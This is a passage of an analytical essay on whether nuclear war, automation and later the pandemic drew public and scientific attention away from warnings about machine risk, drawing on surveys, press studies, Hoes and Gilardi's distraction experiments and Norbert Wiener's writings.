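A third of these scientists took up COVID-19 within a year, which is surprising because they are normally reluctant to change topics. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes sets money aside for topics it wants scientists to study and invites applications. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on, and found that even a small change requires a substantial amount. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a shift of one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", costs four times the usual funding, or about $1 million more a year.

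Similarity to a scientist's earlier work affected the decision to apply much more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports that being among the closest 1 percent of matches had about 100 times as large an effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile.

Scientists who do change fields tend to face a penalty. Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues studied 25.8 million papers and found that the further researchers move from their previous field, the less impact their new work has, according to a press summary from Nature Asia. COVID-19 papers did well in general because demand for them was high, but they too did worse the further the researchers had moved. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a similar penalty even among applicants to doctoral programmes. A recommendation from someone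 who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of that penalty. In 1965 a student who wanted to work on machine risk could have got such a recommendation only from Good.

Because switching topics is difficult, most scientists working on an established topic stay with it when a rival appears. The same difficulty means a neglected topic gains little when a rival disappears, because the scientists who become free will prefer something close to what they already know.

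Early computing may have been more flexible than modern biomedicine because the field was new and many of its members had trained in mathematics or engineering. A programmer in 1960 had less specialised knowledge to abandon than a molecular biologist has now, so Myers's figures probably overstate what it would have cost to interest a programmer in machine risk.

### From the pandemic to the Cold War

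The pandemic gives a rough idea of how much attention a very large competing issue can take from other topics. A topic that loses 80 percent of its attention to a rival would otherwise have had five times as much. The table shows this multiple for the main results, generously assuming that competition caused all of each fall.

| What fell | Fall | Attention without the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Climate links on US Facebook, spring 2020 (Spisak and colleagues) | 80% | 5 times as much |
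| Share of UK tweets with "climate" (Evensen and colleagues) | 56% | 2.3 times |
| New projects by scientists not working on COVID-19 (Gao and colleagues) | 36% | 1.6 times |
| "Climate change" tweets, 2019 to 2021 (Smirnov and Hsieh) | 34% | 1.5 times |
| Non-COVID studies in nine medical journals (Raynaud and colleagues) | 18% | 1.2 times |
| Papers on unrelated biomedical subjects (Riccaboni and Verginer) | 10–12% | 1.1 times |

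The largest of these effects, if applied to machine risk, would turn two magazine articles a year into ten, which readers might have noticed. The effects on science are much smaller. Multiplying the nine entries in Muehlhauser's timeline by 1.6 would give about fourteen, still very few.

The pandemic's effects on other topics lasted months or a few years, but machine risk stayed obscure for decades, so losses could build up. A project that nobody started in 1962 could not train students to start others in 1970. Suppose two researchers had taken up machine risk in 1960 and, without competition, their field would have doubled every ten years. It would have had 16 members by 1990. If competition had cut its growth rate by 36 percent throughout, it would still have had seven or eight. To reduce the field to almost nobody, competition would have had to stop the first two researchers from starting.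 The pandemic studies provide little evidence about that, because they followed subjects that already had thousands of people working on them.

Displacement could also weaken over time. The link between COVID-19 and the mood of climate tweets weakened from 2020 to 2022, perhaps because people got used to the virus, as they may have got used to the nuclear bomb. The arenas in which issues compete for attention can also grow far more over several decades than in one year.

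Climate change had advantages in 2020 that machine risk lacked in 1960. Many scientists, campaigners and reporters worked on it, and they were still there when the wildfires came and sharing briefly recovered. Most people had also already made up their minds about it, which may be why their answers to Evensen and colleagues barely changed. Readers of Wiener's article had no such settled opinion, so if machine risk lost their attention, they might never have begun to worry about it. The survey evidence that worry survives distraction therefore does not apply to machine risk.

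The finding that worry spreads is harder to reconcile with the crowding-out explanation. If fear of a virus made people more worried about terrorism, fear of nuclear war could also have made them readier to believe that machines were dangerous, provided somebody raised the subject. Disruption such as laboratory closures probably caused much of the damage to science in 2020. It had no real counterpart in the Cold War, when military money was building up computer laboratories.

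Because it is very hard for researchers to change subject, few computer scientists would have turned to machine risk when the Cold War ended and the nuclear threat eased around 1991, even if nuclear weapons had been keeping them from it. Newcomers would have been more likely to take it up, and the early interest did come partly from outsiders such as the extropians and Bostrom.

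## Survey experiments on whether AI risks distract from one another

Since 2023, the usual complaint has been that machine risk crowds out other issues, the reverse of the historical complaint. In May of that year, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and company heads signed it. Critics replied that such talk draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Their claim is easier to test than the historical one, because researchers can show people a warning and see whether their other concerns change.

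### The distraction argument

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, complained in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that hypothetical risks distract the public and regulators from concrete harms. Britain's House of Lords has warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

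*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the most careful version of the distraction argument, one that doesn't depend on how frightened the public is. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can't study every danger, and funding goes to whatever society treats as a priority. People also take cues from one another about what to attend to, so attention tends to concentrate on one issue. If extinction becomes a global priority, other problems will therefore get less attention and funding. Some laws might also conflict. Limits on the open release of AI models could help prevent a system from escaping control, but they could also make it harder to inspect models or prevent monopolies. Richards and colleagues would still fund some research on extinction, but they object to ranking it with nuclear war and pandemics.

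In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp gave a reason why the competition might favour extinction risk over present harms. If you multiply even a 1 percent chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result outweighs any harm to people alive now, so a funder who reasons this way will always put extinction risk first. They pointed out that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

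These examples show that people worried about extinction had money and access, but not that anyone else lost money or access as a result. The $336 million displaced work on bias only if the donors would otherwise have funded that work, and donors who care most about future generations might well have funded work on pandemics instead. The order of events is also uncertain. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT may have caused the boom in investment, which then led to more concern about extinction. If so, the warnings did not create the excitement about AI, as critics claim they did.

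### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the argument on individuals. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

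One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms to society, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks (catastrophes for humanity as a whole), immediate risks and benefits on three questions: how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it ("capability"), whether the problem would occur within ten years ("likelihood"), and how significant it would be if it did ("impact"). The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. A dash means the article reports no figure, and an asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant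 after correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms (1–5 scale) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1–10 scale) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5 scale) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10 scale) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10 scale) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
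| Impact of immediate harms (1–10 scale) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In February that concern even rose, much as worry about the virus seemed to spread to other threats during the pandemic.

The drop of 0.42 in May is the only result that supports the distraction argument, and it only just missed significance after the correction (adjusted P = 0.051). People may have found discrimination less serious after reading about extinction, even if they thought it no less likely. The drop did not appear again in the June experiment, which was larger and had everyone rate every statement. The June figures (+0.11, P = 0.45) imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a drop as large as the one in May but not a slight one.

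In June, participants thought AI was less likely to cause existential harms than immediate ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which is surprising if they were imagining the end of humanity. Perhaps they found a catastrophe too abstract to rate, or used the top of the scale for anything that sounded serious.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a critic of exaggerated claims about AI, responded to the article by saying that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in people's opinions, which the article tested, from distraction among the advocates who influence policy, and thought neither had happened. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026)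 is more cautious, accepting the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but treating the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as unsettled.

That caution seems right, because participants could give every risk a ten and so didn't have to care less about one to care more about another. An editor who prints five stories about extinction has to leave out five others, whereas Hoes and Gilardi added five headlines to a participant's day and took nothing away. They also measured the effect of only a single exposure. Their results are good evidence that people don't worry less about other AI risks just after reading about one of them, but little evidence about arenas with a limited carrying capacity, such as a newsroom, a legislature or a foundation. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful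 to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. An experiment in which real editors or grant officers divided a fixed budget would come closer to testing the version of the distraction claim that Richards and colleagues defend.

The results may also be out of date because participants answered in 2024, before the warnings of 2026. That year, about 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

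### A test that forced people to choose

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did make people choose between messages about AI. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages were split evenly among six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

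Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Those about existential risk scored lowest overall, but the abstract's claim that they did worst "across all demographics" is overstated, since they came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers work in campaigning and communication at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to demand regulation of AI. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But they had already argued on psychological grounds that such messages put people off. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to describe a danger, and one badly worded message about an AI therapist was enough to pull down the average for mental health.

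This method measures how people rank the risks when each gets the same amount of space. It can't detect displacement. A message can score well only if people prefer it to others, so the scores would look much the same whether or not concern about jobs reduced concern about extinction. Gallup's question about the most important problem has a similar limitation.

Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, then press for measures that would also help against catastrophes, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability rules. In effect, they recommend absorption as a strategy. They admit that this strategy might produce only shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots, which would do little about a machine with the wrong goal.

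Trippenbach and colleagues' data on Google searches offer slight evidence that near and remote risks can gain attention together. Searches for "AI extinction" rose in August 2025, when newspapers were reporting the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The researchers treated the rise as a by-product of that story.

### Money, laws and newspaper space after 2023

The evidence on institutions is observational. An online analysis from late 2023 looked for signs that the extinction warnings of that spring had drawn attention or money away from other AI causes. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. The analysis found that Google searches for 11 of 14 topics, people and organisations connected with current harms were more common after the warnings than in the months before.

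Interest in all aspects of AI was growing, so the analysis also estimated the effect of extinction searches while holding general interest in AI constant. For ten of the 14, the estimated effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Searches rose for two, including the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. They fell very slightly for "AI ethics", and for "copyright" they fell by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in interest in extinction. Copyright covers much more than AI, and other events could have affected both kinds of search, so these estimates are weak evidence for or against distraction.

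Funders continued to support work on current harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. But nobody knows what the same groups would have received without the warnings, and foundations may decide on grants many months before they announce them. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The best evidence for the critics is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held that November, where three of the four round tables on risks concerned subjects related to extinction.

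Newspapers do not seem to have covered extinction much at the expense of nearer harms. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read 74 opinion articles about AI published in Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. A short-term risk was the core argument in 31 articles and a long-term risk in 11, four of which were by the same mathematician. Both kinds became more common after the release of ChatGPT, but articles on short-term risks increased more. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risks ranked fifth among six kinds of AI risk in news coverage worldwide.

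The contrast is sharper in American state governments. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, examined reports from 18 state committees on AI. Sixty-one percent mentioned unfair discrimination and 44 percent mentioned inequality or worse jobs. None mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, although 48 percent of the research documents they used for comparison did. (Those documents were catalogues of AI risks, so they were bound to mention more of them.)

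This is the reverse of what the critics feared. The reports covered near problems and left out machine risk, which looks like the pattern that the historical claim describes. But lack of space is a poor explanation. Some of the reports ran to 100 pages, and Migineishvili and colleagues counted even brief mentions of a risk, so a committee that thought machine risk mattered could have included a sentence about it. More likely, its members did not believe in the danger, had not heard of it, or thought it was a matter for the federal government.

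### From near problems to the remote one

Hoes and Gilardi's article gives effect sizes only for the extinction headlines, so it doesn't test the historical claim's assumption that near problems take attention from a remote one. But one of their groups read about immediate harms and then rated existential risks. Their data are public, so anyone could check whether that group's ratings were lower than the control group's.

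The effect may depend on which risk people read about. People remember that they could lose their jobs without news coverage, so reading about extinction may do little to reduce that worry. Concern about a remote danger could be easier to displace, because people may think of it only when somebody mentions it. Even if reading about jobs had no effect on concern about extinction, editors and funders could still have passed over Wiener's warning.

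The studies offer some support for the weak-claim explanation. A survey gives every risk equal space, yet Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought existential harms less likely than immediate ones, and Trippenbach and colleagues' participants found messages about existential harms the least compelling. If readers in 1960 had similar views, machine risk would have ranked low even without other issues competing for attention. Nuclear war was a remote catastrophe too, but Trippenbach and colleagues point out that early campaigners against it could appeal to people who remembered bombed cities.

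Hearing the argument at length can change people's minds, though. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk, discussion and question session at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20 percent lowered it. Most of Wiener's readers were newcomers, so a similar event might have persuaded some of them, and competition from other issues could have made such events rarer. But the people at Harvard had chosen to attend and had already seen what AI could do, whereas Wiener could offer his audience only a program that played checkers.

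## What the public and the press said about thinking machines, 1945 to 2000

The crowding-out explanation assumes that machine risk received little attention, but press coverage from the time only partly supports this. Newspapers called computers "brains" from 1946, business magazines asked whether machines would outwit people, and in 1963 a sociologist found a distinct undercurrent of unease about machines that think. Americans had many chances to read about thinking machines but almost none to join, fund or testify for a group that wanted to keep such machines under control.

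### Electronic brains in the headlines

In February 1946 the US Army showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer at the University of Pennsylvania. The mathematician Arthur Burks had it add 5,000 numbers in one second. It then calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds, 10 seconds less than the shell would have taken to reach its target.

*ENIAC* (Martin, 1995) examined the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947. Reporters called the ENIAC computer a "magic brain", a robot and a "mechanical Einstein". Its builders objected, and John Mauchly, one of its two inventors, explained to a schoolchild that a calculating machine could do arithmetic but not algebra. The British physicist D. R. Hartree wrote to the London *Times* to complain about the phrase "electronic brain". In 1946 even Turing, who five years later expected machines to take control,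 rejected the idea that a machine could completely replace the human brain.

The headlines made thinking machines familiar, but the ones Martin reprints are boasts and jokes, not warnings. The *Los Alamos Times* called ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein" to praise its speed and accuracy.

Martin argued in an earlier article, "The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine" (1993), that such coverage shaped public opinion for decades. Her evidence is that people later described computers in much the same terms as the headlines had. This suggests an influence but doesn't establish one, because nobody had surveyed the public before 1946 and people could have got the same ideas from science fiction. The press articles also come from inventors' papers collected for a lawsuit, so they may not be typical of what newspapers printed.

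### Lee's survey of 1963

In May 1963, Robert S. Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes for IBM, surveyed Americans about computers, which few of them had ever seen. The survey consisted of 3,000 personal interviews with a cross-section of the public. Lee published a plain account in the trade magazine Datamation in December 1966 and an academic one, "Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution", in 1970. The Datamation article describes the findings in words and leaves the figures to two conference papers, so it is better evidence of which attitudes existed than of how common they were.

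Most people saw the computer as a useful tool for business, science and the space programme. Lee also found a weaker view, that the computer was an independent thinking machine, and this made people uneasy. He called the two views completely independent, so someone excited about what computers would do for medicine might also find them disturbing.

Lee also found that the unease was not mainly about jobs. People disliked the idea that a machine could do what only human minds had done before, because it made them feel less special and somehow inferior. (This was a convenient result for IBM, whose customers were replacing clerks with its machines, but Lee did not play down the unease itself.)

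If he was right, ordinary people had a feeling about thinking machines that was separate from the debate about automation, and historians would miss it if they read only what people said about unemployment.

That feeling was still some way from a fear of machine risk. According to Martin, people who held the second view agreed with statements such as these about computers:

- They can think like a human being.
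- They make you feel that machines can be smarter than people.
- There is no limit to what they can do.
- They are strange and frightening.
- They are so amazing that they stagger the imagination.

Only one of these statements mentions fear, and at least two could express admiration. None describes a machine that acts against its owner's wishes. A person could agree with all five without ever having thought of the danger in Wiener's example of the bottle factory, which ruins its owner but doesn't make anyone feel inferior.

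Among educated people, Lee also found the most unease in those who had nothing to do with computers, less in those who knew people who used them, and virtually none in those who worked with them directly. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had noticed the same calm in about 60 users of a shared computer at MIT, and concluded that the public's unease was a passing phase. Lee, however, doubted that the finding would hold once non-technical people were conversing with programs that could adapt.

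The pattern may help explain why so few people took up the issue. A campaign about machine risk needed people who understood computers, and those people felt the least uneasy. Perhaps experience had reassured them, or perhaps people who found computers frightening chose other work. Either way, the uneasy public had few potential leaders, however much space newspapers had for the issue.

### Later surveys

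In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), which represented computing associations, and *Time* magazine surveyed Americans' attitudes to computers. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), which appears to describe this survey, reports that a majority thought computers were improving life, but that there was serious concern in several areas.

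A later questionnaire from Creative Computing (1976), a magazine for computer enthusiasts, included statements about jobs, elections and social isolation. Eighty percent of the adults who answered thought computers were best suited to repetitive, monotonous tasks. Only 57 percent of the young people agreed, because many expected computers to do much more.

Martin wrote that researchers still found significant numbers of people with the "awesome thinking machine" view in 1971, 1981 and 1991. She gave no percentages, so we can't tell from her account whether the view became more or less common. The surveys are also hard to compare. The 1981 survey was of Australians, who worried about losing their jobs, dehumanisation and how much control computers could have over their lives.

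AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll, later reported by Donald Michie, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. About as many thought the risk of a machine "takeover" was negligible as thought it was substantial, and far fewer thought it was overwhelming.

This is some evidence against the weak-claim explanation. Two years after Good proposed an association to deal with the dangers, perhaps thirty people in the field might have had a reason to join one. But the poll was small, and Michie said little about how the participants were chosen. "Takeover" could also have meant anything from people relying too heavily on computers to a machine seizing power.

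The same scientists' forecasts suggest why those who saw a substantial risk might have neglected it. Roughly equal numbers expected human-level machine intelligence within 20 years, in 50 years, or later. A scientist who expected it after 2022 could believe in the danger and still reasonably decide that somebody else would have time to deal with it, even if no other issue was competing for attention.

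### How Wiener's warning reached readers

In 1949, according to Freethink, the editor of *The New York Times* asked Wiener for an essay on what the coming machine age would be like. The editor rejected the first draft and asked for another. The second draft already contained Wiener's argument about wishes that come true too literally. The editor rejected it too and asked for a copy of the first, hoping to combine the best of both. Wiener declined because it was too much trouble.

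The editor had asked for the essay and kept trying to get a version he could use, so lack of space was probably not the problem. With a clearer draft or a more patient author, the newspaper's readers might have seen the central idea of machine risk eleven years before the article in *Science*. One essay would hardly have started a movement, but the episode is a rare documented case of a warning failing to get into print, and there is no sign that other news kept it out.

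When Wiener did reach a wide audience, he often talked about something else. Around 1950, Time reported on a dinner in Manhattan at which he gave managers what the magazine called his standard warning. He said automatic factories might arrive too quickly, especially if a third world war took workers into the armed forces and machines replaced them. Those jobs would still be automated when the soldiers came home.

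A vice president of Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computer, assured guests at the same dinner that his company had not created a "Frankenstein" that would turn on society. The machine he was referring to could calculate the pay of 10,000 employees in 40 minutes. Luther Gulick, who headed the Institute of Public Administration, was less confident and estimated that intelligent machines would replace 7.5 million workers within ten years. Readers thus saw the image of a monster that turns on its makers applied to the loss of jobs.

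This is absorption, and Wiener shared responsibility for it with journalists. He chose to talk to managers about jobs, a subject they could act on and he had strong views about.

By February 1964 he was discussing both dangers. When U.S. News & World Report asked whether computers might get the upper hand over people, he said there was definitely a danger and that it came from "intellectual laziness". He said robots taking over the earth would remain science fiction unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike", his name for the machine. It would be suicide, not assassination, he said, if people let machines become smarter than they were.

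He also repeated his point about war games and badly chosen definitions of victory. He wanted machines to show what would happen if somebody pushed the button and, above all, when not to push it.

The magazine gave its readers a fairly accurate account of how a machine could pursue the wrong goal, but the remedy it offered was for people to think harder. Wiener said that computers were being used intelligently in only 10 percent of cases and that the knowledge of how to build them could not be undone, but he proposed no research and no rules for designing them. The accompanying article quoted Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at MIT. He compared computer technology to a river, which people could control with dams but could not stop, and said that a computer was dangerous only in the way that a knife was. The coverage gave worried readers a reason to be careful but no reason to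 ask Congress to act.

### *Fortune* on whether the computer would outwit man

Eight months later, *Fortune* published a long article on the subject, *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), which described three fears. Computers might cause mass unemployment, they might become so intelligent that people would feel hopelessly inferior, or they might give such neat answers that people would stop making important decisions for themselves. The magazine had dismissed the first fear in an earlier article, so most of this one was about the other two.

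Burck relied mainly on Samuel to answer the second. Samuel argued that people would always stay on top, because to make a machine intelligent they must first understand intelligence better than the machine does. He admitted one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

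The article supported this with an estimate that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. By the article's own numbers, the total should have been about $10.5 billion, roughly a hundred-millionth of the printed figure. The brain's 10 billion cells would cost $500 million, and their connections, about 100 per cell, would cost $10 billion. The argument also rested on the fact that nobody knew how the brain's connections were arranged. But a reader who trusted the printed figure would have thought the danger far more remote than the article's assumptions implied.

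Other experts in the article were much less reassuring about what machines would be able to do. Marvin Minsky of MIT expected them to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. Herbert Simon stood by his 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

On the third fear, Burck came close to machine risk. Neisser told him that if machines thought as people do, people would have no more reason to fear them than to fear one another. But he argued that machines don't think this way, because a computer pursues the one problem it has been given and ignores everything else, while a person has many motives at once. This difference would matter a great deal if computers made military or political decisions. Burck also described a recent article in *Science* by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who worried that military computers would react too fast for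 the people nominally in charge. They urged caution until people could say more exactly what they wanted from machines. One of the country's leading business magazines had now published two of the main parts of Wiener's argument, the danger of badly specified goals and the danger of machine speed.

Burck accepted that they had a point, but he called the case one-sided because it was based on supposition instead of experience. He argued that "the very fact that the warnings have been given is evidence" that people would probably heed them. He added that experts were already studying the speed of military computers, and that a company that handed its judgment to a machine would lose to smarter competitors.

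If many readers reasoned as Burck did, publicity could have made action less likely, because each person who heard the warning would assume that the experts had heard it too and were dealing with it. More coverage would not have fixed this, so it is a different failure from crowding out. Burck's point about competition was weaker for armies than for companies, since a country might discover its mistake only in a war.

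### Science magazines and the question of whether machines could think

Martin blamed journalists for the exaggerations and said computer scientists tried to correct them. Natale and Ballatore (2017) disagreed in *Imagining the thinking machine*. They started with about 1,840 articles published from 1950 to 1975 in *Scientific American* and the British magazine *New Scientist*, and closely read about 100 from each. Many of the boldest claims came from researchers. In 1955, for example, the mathematician John Kemeny wrote in *Scientific American* that there was no conclusive evidence of an essential gap between people and machines.

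Natale and Ballatore found three habits in this writing. Writers described computers in words borrowed from biology and psychology. In 1971, for example, *New Scientist* ran a headline saying that a Japanese robot had "real feeling", though the article was about its sense of touch. Writers also answered complaints about what machines could not yet do by pointing to the future, and they argued constantly with critics, which kept the subject interesting.

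Most of the arguments were about whether a thinking machine was possible. The physicist Louis Ridenour calculated in 1951 that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and the power of Niagara to run it. Some authors also discussed the effects on employment. Natale and Ballatore describe no comparable debate about how to control a thinking machine once it was built, but they were studying how authors promoted the idea and may not have been looking for such a debate.

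Scientists and philosophers who might otherwise have discussed the danger of such machines argued instead about whether they could exist, which was a natural question to settle first. Sceptics who thought they could not had no reason to discuss the danger. If anything drew attention away from machine risk in these magazines, it was this closely related argument, more than nuclear war or pollution.

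### *The New York Times* after 1986

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles published from January 1986 onwards. They selected over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three people to read each one. The readers marked whether the paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic and whether it expressed particular hopes and fears, including the fear of losing control of powerful AI systems.

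In thirty years they found only 231 mentions of loss of control, fewer than eight a year in a newspaper that published about 100,000 articles a year. The early years must have been below that average, because the newspaper published far fewer articles about AI before 2009, and in the 1980s the share of those articles that mentioned loss of control was less than a third of what it later became. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

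The count is rough. A paragraph qualified if one of its three readers saw the fear in it, and when Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. But their search would also have missed any article that described a dangerous "computer" without using one of their three terms. If journalists were discussing machine risk as a problem of missile systems, the count would leave out much of that discussion.

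Fast and Horvitz found that coverage of AI fell to its lowest level in 1995. If the Cold War had been keeping thinking machines out of the newspaper, coverage should have grown after about 1991. They linked the decline to the "AI winter", a loss of confidence and funding that began in 1987 after the field had failed to meet expectations. Editors seem to have responded more to what the machines could do than to how much other news there was.

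This evidence comes from one newspaper and concerns AI in general. Disappointment with AI may have hidden a small gain in attention from the end of the Cold War, but any such gain was too small to offset the effect of that disappointment. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that competing news was the main obstacle.

### Unease without an organisation

Wiener warned about thinking machines in public, and magazines printed his warnings. But the unease Lee measured was mostly private, and nobody was organising the people who felt it.

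Penn State's account of research by a scholar named Yood describes cartoons of the period that reflected the fear of losing jobs, in which a boss tells an employee that the company has an electronic brain to do the thinking. The makers of business machines were worried enough to start a public relations campaign, and they testified before Congress that electronic brains did not destroy jobs. Congress was therefore hearing about electronic brains as an employment issue.

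Companies also responded to the fear of machines taking over. After Wiener's lecture, IBM experts gave assurances that electronic brains were no threat to man's world, according to a newspaper clipping reproduced by Freethink. Lee, who also worked for IBM, considered the image of an all-powerful machine false and unhealthy. The people with a professional interest in the public's unease therefore mostly wanted to calm it, and no comparable group was paid to investigate whether it was justified.

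The idea of a dangerous thinking machine reached the public, so competition for attention cannot have kept it entirely from public view. It might have prevented sustained coverage, or drawn away the scientists and donors who could have built an organisation. Surveys of the general public provide little evidence for or against either possibility.

These surveys also cannot show how the fear compared with others, because people were not asked to rank thinking machines against nuclear war, unemployment or pollution. A person who told an interviewer that computers were strange and frightening might have thought about them every week or never before the interview. Unease about computers could have lasted for decades without getting much attention, as worry about climate change did for a while during the pandemic.

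A better test would use the original answers to Lee's survey. If he or anyone else also asked the same people how much they worried about war or losing their jobs, researchers could check whether those who worried most were less uneasy about thinking machines, as we would expect if people have a finite pool of worry, or more uneasy. Even then, a single survey from May 1963 could not show what would have happened to that unease if the other worries had gone away.

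## Nuclear war and automation in the writings and campaigns of the time

People who campaigned about nuclear war and automation left letters, memoranda and official reports, many of which also discuss dangerous machines. If the two issues displaced machine risk, we should find people who took Wiener's warning seriously but were too busy to pursue it. If the issues absorbed the warning, it should appear in the campaigns in a changed form. The documents contain some evidence for both, as well as a reply from a well-informed expert who read the warning and rejected it.

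### Wiener's refusal to share missile research

During the Second World War, Wiener worked on predicting the paths of aircraft so that anti-aircraft guns could hit them. After the war, a guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* published his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947).

He knew the refusal would stop nobody, because the company could get the paper from the government, but he wanted to raise the moral issue. He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving out scientific information is not always innocent. In his view, the scientists who built the bomb had ended up putting unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted to use it. He did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

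That January he also made national news by cancelling a talk at a symposium on calculating machines because the military was paying for it, according to Strand's *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*.

In this letter, Wiener worried about guided missiles because they would do what their owners wanted. That danger differs from machine risk, which concerned him in his 1960 article, where he worried that a war machine might not do what its owners wanted. Many Americans therefore first heard of Wiener as a critic of the armed forces.

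Wiener's refusal to do military work seems to have lost him support among scientists. In an introduction to a later edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the historian Steve Heims wrote that Wiener found an audience among the educated public during the Cold War, but that his refusal offended or embarrassed most of his scientific colleagues. According to Heims, they came to see him as an eccentric whom they need not take seriously outside mathematics.

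If Heims is right, the best-known person to warn about machines had lost credibility with the people who could have researched his warning, over the separate issue of nuclear weapons. That would have hindered efforts to draw attention to machine risk in a different way from displacement or absorption.

### Push-button war in Wiener's writing and in films

By 1960 Wiener had joined the two subjects in his example of a learning machine that decides when to start a nuclear war. He thought armed forces were probably already doing parts of this work with simpler automatic machines that did not learn. Four years later he told U.S. News & World Report that he had no doubt people were considering learning machines for the decision itself. He added that nobody was an expert in atomic war, because an expert is someone with experience.

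Nuclear war was a good example for Wiener because his argument depends on people having no chance to rehearse and no time to intervene, as in a missile attack. The example also avoids an objection readers could raise about the bottle factory, that its owner should have checked his warehouse.

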